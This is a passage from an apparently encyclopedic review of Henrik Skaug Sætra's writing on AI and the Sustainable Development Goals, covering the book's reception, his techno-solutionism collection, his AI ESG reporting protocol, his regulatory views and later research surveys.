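Sætra acknowledged that the SDGs are an incomplete guide to the ethics of AI. They are suited to finding unequal treatment but tend to miss harms that affect everyone equally. For example, a critic can use them to object to facial recognition that works worse for some ethnic groups. If developers made it equally accurate for everyone, that objection would no longer apply, even though the police could then track the whole population. Sætra thought the goals also neglect the loss of autonomy when automated systems make decisions about people.

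The SDGs touch on these matters in Target 16.10, which calls for the protection of fundamental freedoms, and these could include privacy. However, its indicators concern violence against journalists and activists and laws on access to information, so a country could score well on them while closely monitoring its citizens. Sætra therefore wanted analysts to use human rights and moral and legal theory as well as the SDGs. A right to privacy, for example, protects each person even when a government intrudes on everyone equally.

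He also criticised the goals for assuming that technology will help to solve problems that technology often caused. He suggested that a deeper approach, drawing for instance on indigenous views of nature, might lead to very different solutions. Human rights are less useful here because they restrict what a government or company may do with an AI system but rarely settle whether the system is worth building.

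## Reception and later work (2022 to 2026)

The book attracted little published comment. No academic journal appears to have reviewed it, although *Global Environmental Politics* reviewed a comparable book on AI and sustainability, Peter Dauvergne's *AI in the Wild*, in 2023. Journals often don't review short introductions like Sætra's, so the lack of reviews is weak evidence about the book's quality.

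The publisher's page for Sætra's book carries an endorsement by Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, a legal scholar at Leiden University. He called the book "an excellent read" and praised Sætra for showing both how AI could help with pressing problems and what dangers it poses without oversight. His praise is informed, but it is not an independent review. Publishers use such comments to sell books, and Fosch-Villaronga had published an article with Sætra in 2021 and later co-wrote a chapter for Sætra's edited collection.

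The clearest use of the book by another scholar is in Sætra's collection *Technology and Sustainable Development* (2023). Benedetta Brevini, who studies communication at the University of Sydney, cites the book on the conflict between economic growth and protecting nature. She also quotes Sætra's view that the SDGs rest on a faith in growth and technology. She draws on his criticism of the goals but does not use his method for assessing AI.

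Malmio's 2024 review of AI and social sustainability includes Sætra's February 2021 article among the 62 articles and 11 reports listed in *Appendix 1. Analyzed Articles and Reports*. The list also includes the 2020 study by Vinuesa and colleagues and the McKinsey report, but not Sætra's book. Inclusion means that Malmio found the article relevant, but doesn't imply agreement with it.

### From AI to technology in general

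The 2023 collection, which Routledge published open access, is about whether technology can solve problems it helped to cause. It has 19 chapters by 24 authors, nine of whom were then at Østfold University College. Sætra wrote four chapters alone and a fifth with the sociologist Jo Ese. The subjects range from geoengineering to virtual reality for autistic people.

The subtitle, *The Promise and Pitfalls of Techno-Solutionism*, refers to the belief that we can and should use technology to solve whatever problems we face. Sætra distinguishes this from techno-optimism, which is openness to the possibility that technology will make the world better. A techno-solutionist goes further and wants to organise society so that technical solutions can work.

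Sætra finds it close to absurd to call all technology bad. His example is the COVID-19 pandemic, in which AI and big data achieved little but vaccines were very effective against the worst effects of the virus. Rich countries were considering third and fourth doses when poor countries had hardly begun vaccinating. The vaccine example supports his argument about access much better than his smartwatch example does, because people who went without a vaccine clearly lost something important.

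Brevini's chapter is the closest to the environmental part of the 2022 book. She follows AI from the mines that supply metals for its hardware, through model training and data centres, to the electronic waste that rich countries often send to poorer ones. She proposes a carbon label for technology products, certification for data centres and rules to make devices last longer.

She is right that these costs belong in the assessment, but some of her figures need care. She reports that training a common language model can emit more than 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Emma Strubell and colleagues' estimate covered an automated search through many possible model designs, not one ordinary training run. Her projection that emissions could exceed 14% of the world total by 2040 covers the whole information and communications industry, so she attributes the effects of digital technology in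 general to AI, as Sætra does with smart televisions.

Neil Selwyn, who has studied digital education for 25 years, doubts that technology will do much for SDG 4. He describes projects that promised to transform education for the poor. The "Hole in the Wall" initiative placed unattended computers in some of India's poorest communities, and One Laptop Per Child supplied cheap, sturdy laptops in Africa and South America. Independent observers found that both fell far short of their promises. Free online university courses mostly helped people who were already well educated. Selwyn accepts that individual projects may work, but wants schools to use technology more slowly and modestly. His cases are good evidence against expecting equipment to replace teachers, but weaker evidence against the kind of system Sætra thought promising, which a competent teacher uses in class.

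On SDG 5, Marisa Tschopp and Hanan Salam ask whether AI products for gender equality solve real problems or merely improve a company's image, which they call "fem washing". They interviewed 12 experts and collected ideas from workshops in Ireland, Australia and Mexico. The discussions covered violence against women, healthcare, the pay gap, unpaid work and funding for women's businesses. Tschopp and Salam complain that hardly anyone has measured what such products achieve. Their own study doesn't fill that gap, because informed opinions from interviews and workshops cannot establish whether a product has helped women.

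Imad Antoine Ibrahim, a legal researcher, puts politics before technology in a chapter on what he calls the "fallacy of disruptive technologies". Sætra had made a similar point about AI in February 2023, when he told Pondering AI that the technology's benefits depend on political action that is controversial, difficult and sometimes unlikely.

### What companies should report

In *The AI ESG protocol*, published in October 2022, Sætra proposed a tool for assessing and disclosing the ESG effects of a company's AI and data. He wanted to close a gap he had found in the sustainability reports of Google and Microsoft. He had already criticised Microsoft for its selective good examples, and he found that the figures in both companies' reports showed almost nothing about the effects of AI. He told Pondering AI that a company could score highly under the main reporting standards without explaining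 how its AI affects sustainability.

His solution is to divide the reporting into tiers. The first tier applies to every company and covers general matters such as greenhouse gas emissions and board diversity. The second and third tiers cover the company's sector and activities in more detail. A company that sells recruitment software, for example, would report its emissions like any other, but might also have to explain how it checks that the software treats applicants fairly.

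Some questions would call for figures and others for a short written answer, for instance on how the company governs its use of AI. Sætra designed the protocol to supplement existing standards because he thought a completely new system would be harder for companies to use. He also found in his consulting work that managers understood AI ethics concerns more easily when he presented them as business risks.

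The tiers should produce more relevant information, but the company still answers questions about itself. Written answers are also hard to compare. Sætra acknowledged that financial firms want indicators and rankings because they have no time to study every company in detail.

Sætra expected the market to reward companies that governed their AI well. This is plausible for harms that lead to fines, lawsuits or lost customers, but less so for a widening gap between rich and poor countries, one of his main concerns in the book, because that gap may cost investors nothing.

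Others have since worked on the same problem. *Integrating ESG and AI* (2024) presents a framework for investors to assess how important AI is to a company and how seriously the company takes its responsible use. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) advise companies on which information about AI to include in their financial and sustainability reports. The organisation was still testing a draft in July 2026, nearly four years after Sætra's protocol. These projects confirm that the gap was real, but their resemblance to his work is not by itself evidence that they drew on it.

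### Regulation and the climate

Sætra did not think society should rely on companies' goodwill. In the February 2023 interview, he said that reading Hobbes and Machiavelli had made him sceptical about human nature, and that companies exist to gain and grow. He mentioned the clothing company Patagonia as a rare exception. He therefore thought governments should write rules that make even a selfish company behave acceptably. He compared this to Adam Smith's baker, who feeds people because he wants to make money.

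Later that year, in Pondering AI's *Environmental & Social Sustainability w/ Henrik Skaug Saetra*, he called more specifically for a legal duty to disclose the environmental effects of training and running AI systems. Estimates for ChatGPT varied wildly, and he believed that Microsoft, whose cloud service ran it, could easily supply better figures. A duty to report would also push researchers to develop better ways to measure these effects. In general, he preferred rules that apply to any technology, because he thought rules specific to generative AI would always lag behind.

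Better figures would also help test the trade-off he had accepted in February 2023, which was higher emissions from AI in return for modest cuts in emissions from heavy industry. The argument depends on heavy industry emitting far more than AI. If an industry emits 50 times as much as AI, a 2% cut in that industry's emissions offsets a doubling of AI's.

The calculation works only if AI causes the cut and the industry does not use the savings to produce more. Sætra added that people also use AI for things like profile pictures, which cause emissions without helping the climate.

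This was milder than his 2021 verdict on AI and the climate, but not a full reversal. In 2021 he judged the overall effect of AI in an economy driven by growth, whereas in 2023 he described a condition that certain uses might meet. He also still had doubts about growth, and in the 2023 collection he wrote a chapter on the role of technology in alternatives to growth-based development, drawing on the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss. But under the later argument, AI can make a useful contribution before the economic system changes, which the earlier verdict had made seem unlikely.

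### Research on AI and the goals

A much larger survey of the literature now supports some of Sætra's criticisms. For *Artificial intelligence in sustainable development research* (2025), Gohr, Rodríguez and colleagues searched a database in January 2024 for work on each goal and found 14,423 articles. They aimed to include the 100 most cited for each goal, and analysed 792 in total. They found no suitable articles for SDG 17.

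About half of the 792 articles were empirical. Gohr and colleagues classified 291 uses of AI in these studies, and 167 of them were for forecasting or optimising technical systems. Few articles combined advanced AI with a deep knowledge of sustainability, and almost none considered ethics. Gohr and colleagues also found that many users of AI took a techno-optimistic view. This fits Sætra's complaint about isolationist analysis.

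The review also found only seven articles on poverty, none of them empirical, and eight on gender equality. The lack of empirical work on poverty contrasts with the 2020 study's optimistic assessment of that goal, but it does not prove Sætra's more pessimistic view. Gohr and colleagues point out that poverty researchers mostly use qualitative methods or population data. Their search would also have missed a study that mapped poverty with machine learning without mentioning "artificial intelligence" or sustainability, and their choice of the most cited articles favoured established fields.

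Gohr and colleagues are more hopeful than Sætra. They want AI to be central to sustainability research and think that closer cooperation between disciplines could make it more useful, whereas Sætra would first ask whether a problem needs AI. The 66 references in their paper include the 2020 study by Vinuesa and colleagues but nothing by Sætra, though the 792 articles they analysed are in a separate list.

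*The Problem of Sustainable AI*, published in the Weizenbaum Journal in 2024, is much harsher and rejects the whole idea of using AI for sustainability. Its author argues that AI is a network of companies, workers, data and machines, though people usually discuss it as a neutral tool. This is close to Sætra's idea of a sociotechnical system. The author adds that AI has become an ideology, which is why people who know the harm it does still try to make it sustainable rather than consider doing without it. On this view, AI depends on exploiting workers, nature and private life, so using it to repair the damage is circular.

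The article illustrates the point with a story from the journalist Elizabeth Kolbert. Engineers reversed the flow of the Chicago River to serve the region's industry, which opened a route to the Great Lakes for an invasive carp. They later installed an electric barrier to stop the fish. The author sees AI for the climate as another attempt to correct the results of earlier control with more control.

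But the author also reports that the barrier has worked so far. Once the river had been reversed, the barrier was better than letting the carp through. Likewise, AI monitoring may benefit a threatened forest even if a healthy one might not need it. The author accepts that AI could provide good solutions for water, energy and transport, but never compares their benefits with their drawbacks. Sætra at least attempts that comparison, and the fact that AI developed under capitalism cannot settle it.

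The article cites three chapters of the 2023 collection, including Brevini's chapter and Sætra's introduction, but neither his 2022 book nor his article of February 2021. It cites the introduction only for the claim that people still regard AI for sustainability as a purely technological project, an attitude Sætra wrote the introduction to question. Its main argument relies on the philosopher Andrew Feenberg and on earlier critics of AI such as Brevini and Kate Crawford. The overlap with Sætra's position therefore probably comes from a wider tradition of criticism, not from his influence.
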